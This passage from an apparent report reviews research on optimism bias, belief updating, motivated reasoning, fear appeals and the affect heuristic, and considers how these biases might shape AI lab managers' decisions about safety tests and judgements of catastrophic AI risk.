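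The result needs replication. An earlier experiment by the same researchers, with 197 students, found no clear effect, though it was too small to rule one out. In the larger study, more than a quarter of the people who had not read about the appointment wrongly answered a question about their instructions. When the researchers grouped participants by their answers to that question instead of by the message they had received, the odds ratio fell to 1.34 and was no longer statistically significant. The original grouping is the fairer test because it preserves the random assignment, but a replication could still find a smaller effect.

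A treatment makes people more willing to take a test because it gives them an opportunity to act, while a doctor's appointment makes them less willing because it is a burden. Suppose that early action saves the woman in the worked example 20, but the time, money and discomfort involved take away 5 of that. The test is now worth 0.2 × 15, or 3, which is less than the 3.2 she loses to dread, so she refuses it again.

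### A developer deciding whether to run a test

The participants in these experiments were mostly students, patients and online volunteers, so applying the findings to AI developers requires inference. Suppose a lab is about to release a model, and a researcher proposes testing whether it could help someone make a pathogen. A bad result would delay the release by three months, perhaps because the lab has promised to hold back any model with that capability. The manager may have good reasons to refuse, such as a poorly designed test. If she refuses a cheap and informative test, her refusal would look different depending on her motive.

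If she dreads the answer, she will put the test off even if nobody else would ever see the result. She would delay the most frightening tests, but she would probably be more willing to test for a problem her engineers already know how to fix, and would probably have no difficulty with tests for minor faults.

A manager can have a strategic motive for avoiding a test without feeling any dread. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a bad result, and that catching the problem would save the company 10 but the resulting delay would cost it 15. The test is worth 0.2 × (10 − 15) = −1 to the company, however much harm it might spare the public. This manager would object more to a written result than to an informal look, and would be more willing to test if the delay were shorter or the legal risk smaller. The prediabetes study suggests that she might still say, sincerely, that she wants to know.

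People need an excuse not to know only if they have some concern for those affected. A manager who cared nothing for the public could run the test and try to avoid the delay, while one who cared a great deal would run it and accept the delay. Tho Pesch and colleagues found that people who were generous only when they could see the consequences fell between the consistently selfish and the consistently generous on a measure of concern for others. By analogy, the manager most likely to want an excuse is moderately concerned about safety and would feel bound to delay the release if she knew of a problem. She would find it easier to let an optional test go undone than to sign a refusal, and she might be happy to run it after the release.

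She may also be avoiding a hard choice, such as whether a model's value to medical researchers outweighs the risk that it helps a poisoner. If so, she might welcome a rule that made the choice for her. Or she may not have read the proposal.

A lab could get some evidence about why managers skip a test by changing one condition at a time. If they start running it once lawyers can keep the result confidential, fear of liability was probably holding them back. Adding the test to the standard checklist would reveal less, because it would both remind managers who had overlooked the test and remove an excuse for those who were avoiding it.

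## Is unrealistic optimism a real bias, and does it cover disasters shared by everyone?

The evidence that people underestimate their own risks comes mostly from two kinds of study. In comparison studies, people rate their chances of some misfortune against the average person's. In updating studies, they estimate a risk, see a statistic about it and estimate it again. Critics argue that both methods can make reasonable people look optimistic. This criticism has seriously weakened the evidence from comparison studies, while the updating studies have held up better. Nearly all of this research concerns personal misfortunes such as illness or burglary, so it is only indirect evidence about how people judge a disaster that would strike everyone at once.

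### Comparing oneself with the average person

In *Unrealistic optimism about future life events* (1980), the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked 258 college students how their chances of experiencing 42 events differed from their classmates'. Overall, they rated their chances above average for good events and below average for bad ones. Later studies usually used a scale from −3 (much less likely than the average person) to +3 (much more likely). A single low answer may be accurate, since some people really are at low risk. But a whole group can't be below its own average, so researchers took an average score below zero for a bad event as evidence of optimism.

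Harris and Hahn (2011), in a paper also titled *Unrealistic optimism about future life events*, showed how this reasoning can fail. Suppose 5 of every 100 people will get a disease, and all 100 somehow know their own fate. The average risk is 5%. The 95 who will stay healthy have no risk at all, so they rightly answer "below average", and might choose −1. The other 5 choose +3, the highest answer available. The group's score is

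(5 × 3 + 95 × −1) ÷ 100 = −0.8

The group looks optimistic even though nobody has made a mistake. The score would be zero only if each of the five had answered +19. The same arithmetic weakens the earlier example about divorce. If 30% of people have a high risk, the other 70% can all correctly say that their risk is below the mean, though they could not all be below the median.

Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, describe two further problems that a longer scale would not solve. One is that small samples often miss the unlucky minority. Random groups of 20 would contain, on average, one person who will get this disease, but about 36% of groups would contain none and only 26% would contain two or more. Most small studies would therefore have no surplus of high-risk people to balance the low answers.

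The other problem arises because people tend to overestimate how common rare events are, since a guess at a figure near zero has more room to be too high than too low. Suppose everyone thinks the disease affects 10% of people when it really affects 5%, and that 80% of those who will get it have a family history of it, as do 20% of those who won't. Using the odds rule from the bowel-cancer example, people with a family history should put their own risk at about 31%, and people without one at about 3%. Only 23% of people have a family history, so the average answer is about 9%. That is pessimistic by the absolute standard, because the true average is 5%. But the group still looks comparatively optimistic, because its members put their own risk at 9% on average and the average person's at 10%.

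These explanations can be tested against real optimism. If rarity produces the pattern, people should also rate their own chances of rare *good* events as below average, which would look like pessimism. Weinstein's good events included fairly common ones, such as owning a home and living past eighty, so Harris and colleagues gave 102 female students at Cardiff University a similar list of 40 events with rarer good ones added.

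On a scale from −5 to +5, where a negative score means less likely than average, the students' mean score was −0.32 for bad events, in line with Weinstein's result, but −0.46 for good events. They thought themselves more likely than average to own a home (+1.28), which they expected 72 in 100 of their peers to do, and less likely to marry a millionaire (−1.52), which they expected 4 in 100 to do. How common an event seemed explained 58% of the variation between events, and its desirability explained nothing further. A single study of 40 events could miss a small effect of desirability, but rarity clearly accounts for most of the pattern. Four more studies in the same paper also found no optimism once they controlled for the artefacts.

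Another explanation is psychological but doesn't involve hope. In *Egocentrism and focalism in unrealistic optimism (and pessimism)*, Kruger and Burrus (2004) proposed that people think about their own chances and forget to consider everyone else's. Someone who knows she probably won't be struck by lightning may answer "below average" without considering that other people probably won't be either. This explanation also predicts apparent pessimism about rare good events. Harris and colleagues did not try to decide between it and the statistical explanation.

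People may still misjudge their risks, but a score below zero can come from either wishful thinking or arithmetic alone, and much of the older literature consists of such scores.

### Measuring the response to news

Sharot, Korn and Dolan (2011), in *How unrealistic optimism is maintained in the face of reality*, looked at how people change their estimates instead. According to Scientific American's *Neural Responses Reveal Our Optimistic Bent*, they tested 19 people aged 19 to 27 on 80 unpleasant events, such as various diseases. In outline, the task works like this:

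1. The participant reads the name of an event, imagines it happening to them and estimates how likely it is (E1).
2. The screen shows how often the event happens to people in similar circumstances, known as the base rate (BR).
3. After working through a whole set of events, the participant estimates each one again, without seeing the base rates (E2).

If the base rate of a bad event is lower than the first estimate, the participant has received good news. If it is higher, the news is bad. Researchers then calculate how wrong the first estimate was and how far the participant moved towards the base rate:

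estimation error = |BR − E1|

update after good news = E1 − E2

update after bad news = E2 − E1

Suppose a woman puts her chance of burglary at 40%, learns that the base rate is 30%, and later says 32%. Her estimate was off by 10 points, and she updated it by 8. She also puts her chance of a serious fall at 20%, learns that the base rate is 30%, and later says 23%. She was again off by 10 points, but updated by only 3. If she consistently corrects her overestimates of risk more than her underestimates, she can stay optimistic however many statistics she reads. Sharot and colleagues found larger updates after good news than after bad news in 15 of 19 participants (79%).

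### Is the asymmetry an artefact too?

Shah, Harris and colleagues (2016), in *A pessimistic view of optimistic belief updating*, argued that this task also produces false signs of optimism, partly because it can misclassify good news as bad. Garrett and Sharot, who defend the task, illustrate the problem with someone who puts his own chance of being robbed at 10% and that of people like him at 40%. He then learns that the base rate is 30%. This counts as bad news in the task because 30% is higher than 10%, even though he has just learned that robbery is rarer than he thought.

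A rational person in his position would keep the same view of how he differs from others and apply it to the correct base rate:

new odds for himself = odds from the base rate × (his old odds for himself ÷ his old odds for others)

His old odds were 1 to 9 for himself and 2 to 3 for others, so he thought his odds were a sixth of theirs. The base rate gives odds of 3 to 7, and a sixth of that is 1 to 14, or about 7%. He should therefore lower his estimate from 10% to 7%. The task would record this as an update of −3 after bad news, as though he had moved the wrong way.

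Rational people can look biased even if researchers correctly sort news into good and bad. Suppose two people both believe, correctly, that their odds are half the average. One thinks the base rate is 40%, the other thinks it is 20%, and both learn that it is 30%. The first should lower their estimate of their own risk from 25% to about 18%, a change of 7.4 points, and the second should raise theirs from 11% to about 18%, a change of 6.5 points. The good news has a larger effect only because of how odds convert to percentages. For people whose odds are twice the average, bad news should have the larger effect.

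Shah and colleagues also ran the test with good events, and participants responded more to bad news than to good news. Across five experiments they found no evidence of optimistic updating overall, and concluded that nobody yet had a robust way to test for it.

Garrett and Sharot (2017), in *Optimistic update bias holds firm*, replied to each point. Participants in two earlier studies had estimated the base rate as well as their own risk, and the asymmetry remained when news was sorted by whether it was better than each person had assumed for others. In data from 32 people, responses to good news were also closer to the rational benchmark than responses to bad news. Shah and colleagues had simulated people who mostly believed they had below-average odds, but the odds these participants gave themselves were on average 1.12 times those they gave other people, which was not significantly different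 from equal. At that ratio, converting odds to percentages should produce little or no asymmetry.

Garrett and Sharot attributed Shah and colleagues' results for good events to the materials used. Shah and colleagues had made up base rates for events that have no statistics, such as going to a friend's birthday party, and most of their base rates for both good and bad events were low. If the base rate is 10%, a first guess can be 90 points too high but at most 10 points too low, so there is more room to correct downwards. A downward correction is a response to good news if the event is bad, but to bad news if the event is good.

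To show the size of this problem, Garrett and Sharot simulated 1,000 experiments in which the second estimate was a random number between the first estimate and the base rate. With the low base rates, every simulated experiment showed "optimism" about bad events and "pessimism" about good ones. With base rates centred on the middle of the scale, about 5% showed an asymmetry, as expected by chance. They then ran a new experiment on everyday events, with base rates from a survey of what had happened to people in the previous month, and found optimistic updating for both good and bad events. Their simulation does support the critics in one respect, because a poor choice of events can produce the bias from random answers.

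Burton, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Optimism where there is none*, tested whether hope causes the asymmetry. If it does, the asymmetry should disappear for events that nobody cares about. In three preregistered experiments with 300 people in total, they found an apparent asymmetry for neutral events too. They also reported that results varied between samples and methods of analysis in ways they could not interpret.

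Garrett and Sharot, who defend the task, tried to replicate this in *There is no belief update bias for neutral events* (2023) with 100 people and 39 mundane events, such as buying laundry detergent in the next two weeks. They analysed only the events each participant had rated as neutral, about 19 per person, and found no significant difference between upward and downward updates (p = 0.74).

They also re-examined the data from Burton and colleagues, including a fourth experiment, and concluded that the effect was absent from most of it. That conclusion is too strong. When they pooled all four experiments, one method gave clear evidence of an asymmetry (p = 0.001), and three others gave p-values of 0.06 or 0.07, just above the usual threshold. The reanalysis also illustrates the complaint about inconsistent methods, since two comparisons with the same rational benchmark in the second experiment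 gave p-values of 0.044 and 0.784.

Both sides' results could be correct. Garrett and Sharot changed the events and base rates because they thought the originals were flawed, so they tested whether a better version of the task is free of the artefact. Their null result suggests that it is, which makes the asymmetry found for unwelcome events in similar versions of the task more believable. But they did not preregister the study, and 100 participants might be too few to detect a small artefact.

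### Beliefs about money, and what survives

Researchers can avoid most of these difficulties by telling participants the starting probability. In *Belief updating*, an experiment on purely financial beliefs, participants saw two urns, one with five blue balls and three red, the other with five red and three blue. They were told the chance that the computer had picked the mostly blue urn, which ranged from one in six to five in six. They then saw five draws from the chosen urn and re-estimated that chance after each one. A blue ball multiplies the odds on the mostly blue urn by 5/3, so someone who started at 50% should move to 62.5% after one blue ball.

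For some participants, one urn paid a larger bonus than the other, so a draw could be good or bad news, but this made no difference to how they updated. On average they stayed close to Bayes' rule, and although individuals differed a lot, no sizeable group favoured good news. Earlier experiments on updating, many of them about people's own intelligence or looks, had variously found a stronger response to good news, a stronger response to bad news, and no difference.

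So a financial stake alone doesn't seem to bias how people update. In the negotiation experiment by Babcock and colleagues, people who knew which side they were on did read the same legal file differently. But a legal file leaves far more room for interpretation than a coloured ball does, and so does evidence about catastrophic AI risk.

When people judge their own risk of ordinary misfortunes, they probably respond somewhat more to good news than to bad. The effect is hard to measure, its size is uncertain, and it doesn't extend to every belief people have a stake in. The evidence reviewed here therefore supports a more modest view than that of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, whom Harris and colleagues quote as describing optimism as "the most significant of the cognitive biases".

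### Can people be optimistic about a disaster that spares nobody?

Human extinction would kill everyone, so each person's risk from it is the same as the average person's, and comparative optimism in its usual form does not apply. People can still be comparatively optimistic about who would cause a disaster, as when the head of a lab trusts their own lab's precautions more than a rival's. They can also show absolute optimism by thinking extinction less likely than the evidence warrants.

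The tendency to favour good news seems to be weaker for risks to people in general. In *How Robust Is the Optimistic Update Bias* (Garrett and Sharot, 2014), participants' starting beliefs could explain the asymmetry between their responses to good and bad news about how common misfortunes were in the population. For news about their own risks, the asymmetry remained after accounting for starting beliefs. Globig, Blain and Sharot (2022) found a similar divide in levels of optimism. According to *Optimistic bias in updating beliefs about climate change* (Kube, Huhn and Menzel, 2025), people in that study were optimistic about their own futures but less so about global issues.

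Pessimism about the world is hard to reconcile with optimism about one's own future when the risk is human extinction. If a woman thinks there is a 10% chance of human extinction in the next thirty years, she can't consistently put her own chance of dying in that period below 10%. Someone who is pessimistic about the world but hopeful about her own future might be underestimating her own risk, or she might not really believe what she says about the world.

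### News about the climate

Kube and colleagues adapted the updating task to climate change, the closest this research comes to a disaster shared by everyone. Participants read 20 scenarios about harmful consequences of climate change, estimated how likely each one was, saw the current scientific projection and estimated again. Both the estimates and the projections were about the world, so there was no confusion between one's own risk and other people's. The researchers divided each update by the estimation error so that large errors would not distort the comparison.

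In the first study, 109 people in Germany did not, on average, respond more to good news than to bad. About 43% responded more to good news and 48% more to bad news. An earlier study by Kube and colleagues also found no significant asymmetry for climate news. How people updated their beliefs didn't predict how environmentally friendly they said their behaviour was, though the seven-question measure of behaviour was not very reliable.

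The second, larger study of 604 people did find an asymmetry, with 47% responding more to good news and 33% more to bad news. The average difference was small, at 0.16 standard deviations.

Kube and colleagues think the first study had too few participants to detect such a small effect. That can't be the whole explanation, because the first study's average was slightly in the opposite direction, and its 95% confidence interval (−0.31 to 0.06) excludes the second study's estimate. The number of scenarios may also matter. The first study's comparison used all 20 scenarios, while the second's used only the first ten because participants watched a video halfway through. In the second study the asymmetry shrank in the later scenarios, even among people who watched a video unrelated to the climate, so the bias may fade as people get used to the task.

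Four weeks later, 407 of the participants repeated a 50-item questionnaire about their behaviour. Those who had favoured good news reported slightly less environmentally friendly behaviour than their earlier answers predicted. The relationship was statistically significant but accounted for less than 1% of the variation between people. The behaviour was self-reported, a third of the participants had dropped out, and the researchers hadn't preregistered this analysis. They suggest that people who discount bad news feel less urgency, but they didn't measure it.

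The videos were meant to change how people updated and behaved. One showed the dangers of climate change, and another added steps individuals could take. A third explained biases in how people judge risk and included part of a talk by Sharot on optimism. The control group watched a scene from the football film *Bend It Like Beckham*. None of the climate or bias videos reduced the asymmetry or changed behaviour significantly more than the football scene.

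After watching the videos about danger, women reported more environmentally friendly behaviour than before, and men reported less. Men who had watched the football scene reported more. Only a quarter of the participants were men, and they were spread over four groups, so the result needs replication before anyone designs a campaign around it.

### Updating during a pandemic

*Effects of experiencing the COVID-19 pandemic on optimistically biased belief updating*, by Khalid, Morlaas and colleagues (2025), compares people in France before, during and after a disaster that affected everyone. The researchers gave the standard task, with 40 personal misfortunes such as tooth decay, to four groups: 30 people in October 2019, 34 during the strict lockdown of spring 2020, 31 in May 2021, and 28 in June 2022, after the state of emergency ended. The usual asymmetry appeared in 2019, faded in both pandemic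 groups and returned in 2022. It also shrank among 28 people from the 2019 group who repeated the task during the first lockdown.

The change during the pandemic came from a weaker response to good news, while the response to bad news did not change significantly. Khalid and colleagues also fitted mathematical models to the answers. In the model that best fit the answers from outside the pandemic, people corrected a fraction of each error, and a larger fraction when the news was good. In the model that best fit the answers from during the pandemic, people followed Bayes' rule without favouring either kind of news.

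The pandemic may not have caused the change. Everyone tested during it took part online, while everyone tested before or after it took part in a laboratory, so the setting could explain the change instead. The same problem applies to the people who took the test twice, who had also had practice by the second test. The groups were small, and the researchers did not measure stress or anxiety directly.

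If the pandemic was responsible, a vivid threat can weaken the preference for good news. There is less reason to expect the same effect in people judging catastrophic AI risk, which has so far lacked the daily death counts and closed schools that made the virus hard to ignore. Khalid and colleagues asked about everyday personal risks, so their results don't show whether people judged the pandemic itself accurately.

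### Misplaced effort without optimism

People can also make poor decisions about extinction risks when they know the exact probabilities. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, asked Americans to imagine running an organisation that works to prevent human extinction. Participants divided $100 million between projects to prevent three independent disasters. They knew how likely each disaster was and how much the money would reduce that probability. Their goal was to maximise the chance that none of the disasters happened.

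Humanity has to survive every one of the disasters, so the probabilities of survival multiply. Elga and colleagues give an example with two disasters, which humanity has a 4% and a 40% chance of surviving. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%:

9% × 40% = 3.6%

4% × 80% = 3.2%

The smaller improvement is better because it more than doubles the overall chance of survival, while the larger one doubles it. If the same money would raise the chance of surviving either risk by the same number of percentage points, it should go first to the risk humanity is less likely to survive.

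The 783 people in the main experiment gave more money to projects where it would achieve more. But they gave too little to the risks with the lowest odds of survival and spread the budget too evenly. According to a model of their choices, they weighted the odds of survival only about a quarter as heavily as the best plan required.

A simpler example with invented numbers shows how an even split can be worse than spending everything on one disaster. Suppose humanity has a 40% chance of surviving one disaster and a 70% chance of surviving another, and the whole budget would add 20 percentage points to either. Spending everything on the more dangerous one gives a 60% × 70%, or 42%, chance of surviving both. An even split gives 50% × 80%, or 40%, and spending everything on the safer one gives 40% × 90%, or 36%.

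Elga and colleagues tried presenting the problem differently to another 1,289 people. Some saw the chance of surviving each disaster instead of the chance that it would happen. Others also saw how many times higher the full budget would make each chance of survival, which was the comparison they needed. Neither version improved decisions. The multiplying factors seemed to confuse people, since 59% of that group failed a comprehension check, compared with about a third of the others.

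The researchers told participants the probabilities, so people could make this mistake without underestimating any danger. A government could therefore estimate every extinction risk accurately and still spend too little on the worst one. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete spending plans, each labelled with the overall risk that would remain, but they haven't tested this. They assumed that each extra dollar does as much good as the last, which is rarely true in practice. They call for a replication with policymakers.

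## What do people do with a threatening message they cannot avoid?

Suppose a heavy coffee drinker reads that caffeine causes a serious disease. She can demand more studies before she believes it, point out that a tea company paid for the research, decide that the danger applies only to people who drink more than she does, or turn the page and think about something else. These are the common forms of defensive processing. All of them are sometimes reasonable, because some studies are weak and some warnings do apply to other people, so researchers have had trouble telling defensive readers from sensible sceptics.

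### Asking more of unwelcome evidence

In 1987 the psychologist Ziva Kunda gave people an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the health risks as serious. Consumption made no difference among men, whom the article didn't threaten. Kunda (1990) describes the experiment in a review of motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by the conclusion one wants to reach.

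Sherman and Kunda (1989) studied how people reach such a verdict. Participants read a detailed account of a study in which caffeine either worsened a serious disease or held it back. The first result was unwelcome to heavy caffeine consumers and the second to light ones. People who faced an unwelcome result listed fewer strengths in the study's methods and rated those methods less sound. They could still tell the strong parts from the weak ones but gave the strong parts less credit.

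Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) measured how much evidence people wanted before they accepted a medical result. In *Use of Differential Decision Criteria for Preferred and Nonpreferred Conclusions*, Decision Science News reprints the psychologist Daniel Gilbert's description of the experiment. Participants put saliva on a strip of paper that supposedly detected a dangerous enzyme deficiency. The researchers told some of them that the strip would turn green if they had the deficiency, and others that it would turn green if they didn't. The strip was ordinary paper and never changed colour. Participants who thought green meant they were healthy waited longer before accepting that it wouldn't change.

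Other people stop listening to the message. In experiments by Brock and Balloun (1967), which Golman and colleagues describe, participants heard speeches through static that they could clear by pressing a button. Smokers worked harder to clear a speech denying that smoking causes cancer than one affirming it, and non-smokers did the opposite. People can also accept that a danger is real but believe it doesn't apply to them, as some of those who skipped Ireland's bowel-cancer test did.

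There are limits to what people can talk themselves into. Gilovich (1983), whom Kunda cites, studied sports fans whose team had just lost. They lost some faith in the team unless he reminded them of a fluke that might have decided the game. Kunda concluded that people refute unwelcome evidence when they can and believe it otherwise. This should make ambiguous evidence the easiest to dismiss. Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, report that motivated reasoning seems most common where information is open to interpretation.

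It isn't clear that expertise or careful thought protects against this. Some studies that Hutmacher and colleagues review link scientific reasoning skills to less motivated reasoning, but in others people used these skills to defend what they already believed. Clinical psychologists making diagnoses have also preferred information that fit their views.

### Why a sceptical reader may not be a biased one

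An early study found that smokers were less persuaded than non-smokers by the US Surgeon General's report on the dangers of smoking. They may have been protecting their habit, but Kunda points out that they may instead have thought smoking was fairly safe before they read the report.

The enzyme test has the same weakness, because most students expect to be healthy. Suppose, with invented figures, that a student thinks she has a 5% chance of the deficiency and that the strip is wrong 10% of the time, whether or not she has it. Of 1,000 students like her, 50 have the deficiency, and the strip detects it in 45 of them. It also gives a false alarm to 95 of the 950 healthy students. A bad result is therefore correct in only 45 of 140 cases (32%), whereas a good result is correct in 855 of 860 (more than 99%). She would be right to doubt the bad result and accept the good one, even if she had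 no feelings about either. Varying the meaning of the colour green doesn't solve this, since students in both groups expect the healthy result.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, apply this objection to two standard experiments on political bias. In one, researchers describe the same study to everyone but switch its conclusion, so that it pleases some readers and annoys others. In the other, they keep the information the same but attribute it to a friendly or a hostile political source. Both designs randomise what people read, but switching the conclusion also changes how well the study fits a reader's existing beliefs, and switching the source changes how much the reader trusts it. Either change could alter the reader's judgement even if they had no wish to reach a particular conclusion.

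The objection applies to the best-known experiment in the field. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty two studies, one suggesting that it deters crime and one suggesting that it doesn't. Each side found more fault with the study that contradicted it, and the two sides ended further apart. Motivated reasoning could explain this, but so could each side expecting the contrary study to contain a mistake. After reading a single study, and before seeing any criticisms of it, people on both sides moved towards its conclusion, so they weren't closed to evidence.

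Druckman and McGrath (2019) argue similarly about the political divide over climate change in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation*. They say the evidence for motivated reasoning fits equally well with people who want the truth but disagree about which sources are credible.

Psychologists also disagree about whether it is irrational to judge a study by its conclusion. Hutmacher and colleagues set out the view that a claim contradicting a well-founded belief is more likely to contain an error and so deserves a closer look. The opposing view is that a study's result has no bearing on the quality of its methods, such as whether its sample was large enough. The first view is persuasive only if the original belief was well founded, and people partly choose which sources to trust when forming their beliefs. A researcher who thinks AI catastrophe is unlikely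 will tend to examine an alarming result more closely than a reassuring one. A critic would need to know how the researcher formed that belief before calling this bias.

### Separating what people want from what they expect

One solution is to find people who share the prior belief but have nothing at stake. The men in Kunda's caffeine experiment served this purpose, since they had presumably heard the same things about coffee as the women. Another is to change the motive without giving relevant information. For example, *Self-Affirmation Reduces Biased Processing of Health-Risk Information* (1998) found that recalling their own acts of kindness made heavy caffeine consumers less biased readers.

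Researchers can also assign people a stake at random. In an experiment by Klein and Kunda (1989), participants saw a man get a perfect score on a sample of history questions. Some expected him to be their partner in a trivia game, and others expected him to be their opponent. Those expecting a partner rated him better at history than those expecting an opponent did. The latter still rated him above average, but thought that luck mattered more and that the average student was better at the task. Nobody had any reason beyond the game to think well or badly of him, so prior belief can't explain the difference.

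Political preferences are harder to assign, but researchers can measure them separately from beliefs. *Of preferences and priors* (Celniker and Ditto, 2024) reports four studies with 4,010 participants in total. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a design in which people reported whether they thought a policy worked and, separately, whether they supported it. They then judged the methods of an invented study of that policy. Only some were told the study's result, and the judgements of the others served as a baseline because they had no result to like or dislike. Both preferences and prior beliefs biased the judgements of those who knew the result. The separation isn't perfect, because people may have believed that a policy worked partly because they supported it.

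The Cultural Cognition Project, a research group that studies how values affect people's views of risk, recommends testing people on new issues about which they have no meaningful prior beliefs. If their judgements still divide along political lines, prior belief is a less likely explanation. Some questions about frontier AI may be unfamiliar enough for this test to work with the public, but not with someone who has spent ten years building the systems.

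Motives affect how people judge evidence, but many experiments have probably exaggerated how much. The setting also matters. Kim's *Evidence Can Change Partisan Minds but Less So in Hostile Contexts* reports two survey experiments in which unwelcome information also persuaded political partisans, as long as nothing in the presentation provoked them.

### Taking a side

In the negotiation experiment in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), people read a legal file before or after learning which side they were on. The experiment also avoids the prior-belief problem because it assigned sides at random, so the two sides had no reason to begin with different beliefs. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes the case in more detail. The plaintiff wanted $100,000 after a collision between a car and a motorcycle. Both sides read the same 27 pages,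 and each knew the other had too. They had half an hour to settle, and every five minutes of delay cost each of them $5,000 in legal fees. If they failed to settle, the plaintiff would get whatever a judge had awarded after reading the same file.

The judge had awarded $30,560. Across the group's experiments, plaintiffs predicted an award almost twice as large, on average, as defendants did. In the 1997 experiment, the two sides' predictions differed by an average of $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that did not. Plaintiffs and defendants also rated eight arguments for each side, and both found their own side's arguments more compelling.

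Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. Pairs who knew their roles before reading again settled less often, and the way they weighed the legal arguments accounted for the entire effect. But the effect was so much smaller than in the original that one of their statistical analyses favoured the conclusion that there was none. Hippel and Hoeppner still considered the replication successful, though the evidence for the effect's direction is stronger than the evidence for its size.

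Being assigned a side can change people's predictions even when they have no money at stake. In *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020), 391 American law students were randomly assigned to act as counsel for the government, counsel for the defendant or a judge in a classroom argument of a real insider-trading case. Afterwards they predicted anonymously how the Supreme Court would rule. More than 50% of those who had argued for the government expected it to win, compared with less than 20% of those who had argued against it. The student judges fell in between. In most of the classes, students had known their role for 40 minutes or less. Some saw a reminder that they were no longer advocates and should answer as neutral observers, but it had no detectable effect.

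Spamann avoids calling this motivated reasoning because the bias persists after the role, and any motive it supplied, has ended. Another possible explanation is that people who build a case fit the facts into a coherent story, which then seems true to them. By analogy, an engineer whose manager asks her to write the argument for releasing an AI model might come to believe that argument within the hour, whether or not she wanted the model released.

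### Does frightening people make them defensive?

Many health campaigns try to scare people into action. Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, which she proposed in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992), predicts when this will work and when it will produce defensive processing instead. The person who receives the message goes through two steps:

1. She judges how serious the threat is and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems trivial or remote, she ignores the message.
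2. If it frightens her, she judges whether the recommended response would work and whether she could carry it out.

If a person believes that a response would work and that she can carry it out, she deals with the danger, for instance by booking a test. If she sees no workable response, she tries to reduce her fear instead, by denying the threat, attacking the message or refusing to think about it. In that case, a more frightening message should make her more defensive.

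*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) pooled experiments on 27,372 people. On average, fear appeals moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by 0.29 standard deviations, a fairly small effect. Messages that also told people they could do something effective had about twice the effect of those that didn't (0.43 against 0.21), which supports Witte's emphasis on a workable response. But frightening messages without one still helped a little, and the researchers found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired. Both findings count against the prediction that they mainly make people defensive.

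Peters, Ruiter and Kok had reached a less favourable conclusion in *Threatening communication* (2013). They included only experiments that varied the threat and the response independently and measured behaviour rather than intentions, and just six qualified. In those, a stronger threat changed behaviour only when people had an effective response they felt able to carry out. Kok and colleagues argued in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (2018) that broad averages like Tannenbaum's hide this pattern and encourage campaigns that don't work.

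Both sides find that a threat works best when people are also given a response they can use. They disagree over whether a threat alone does a little good or none, and six experiments are too few to settle that. Even adding a response does not always work. In the study by Kube and colleagues, a frightening climate video that included practical steps changed behaviour no more than a football scene did.

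Nearly all this evidence concerns personal health, so applying it to AI is an inference. A member of the public who hears that AI might kill everyone has no equivalent of a screening test to book, but the head of a lab can delay a release or pay for more safety work. If the model is right, a lab head would take an alarming test result more seriously when it comes with a remedy the lab could realistically carry out.

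### How liking a technology lowers its apparent risk

People can also discount a warning because they like the thing it is about. Ali Alhakami and Paul Slovic's *A psychological study of the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit* (1994) found that people tended to judge activities and technologies as less risky when they judged them more beneficial. One might expect the reverse, since few people would put up with a dangerous technology that had little benefit. The study linked the pattern to whether people felt favourably or unfavourably about each item overall. Psychologists call this the affect heuristic, in which people judge both risk and benefit partly from a general feeling of liking or dislike instead of assessing them separately.

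The correlation could also arise because people come to like a technology after concluding that it is safe and useful. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits*, therefore changed one judgement and measured the other. Participants read about nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives. Each text described either the benefits or the risks as high or low, and gave no information about the other. People told that the benefits were high tended to lower their estimate of the risks, and people told that the risks were high tended to lower their estimate of the benefits. In a separate experiment, the inverse relationship was stronger when people had to answer quickly.

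An example with invented scores shows how this gives benefits too much weight. A woman scores a technology 6 for benefit and 5 for risk, which leaves 1 in its favour. She then learns that its benefit is 8. The risk hasn't changed, so the balance should rise to 3. But the news also makes her like the technology more, so she lowers the risk to 4 and the balance rises to 4, which counts part of the good news twice.

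In *Risky therefore not beneficial*, Efendić and colleagues (2022) repeated the information experiment with more than 1,500 people, and their results supported the original finding. Some participants may still have been making a reasonable guess about what the text left out. For example, a reader who learns that a technology is enormously useful might suppose that engineers have worked hard to make it safe.

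Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern between groups in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, a survey of 1,110 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts. It covered 71 possible effects of AI, in areas from healthcare to warfare. The experts saw lower risks and greater benefits than the public did. The researchers estimated that risk counted about half as much as benefit in the public's overall opinion, and about a third as much in the experts'.

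Those weights don't show that the experts were wrong, because there is no correct ratio to compare them with. The experts may know that some popular fears are unfounded. They may also have chosen their field because they liked the technology. Finucane's method could help separate these explanations. If experts lowered their estimates of AI's catastrophic risk after reading only about its medical benefits, their knowledge of AI probably wouldn't explain the change.

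## Do executives and their organisations show the same biases?

Most people in the studies so far were students, patients, savers or online volunteers. Senior executives might be less biased, since they judge risks for a living and have staff to check the facts, or more biased, because few people can make them listen. Researchers can rarely get executives into a laboratory, so they have mostly studied executives' forecasts and personal financial decisions.

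### Chief executives who keep their options

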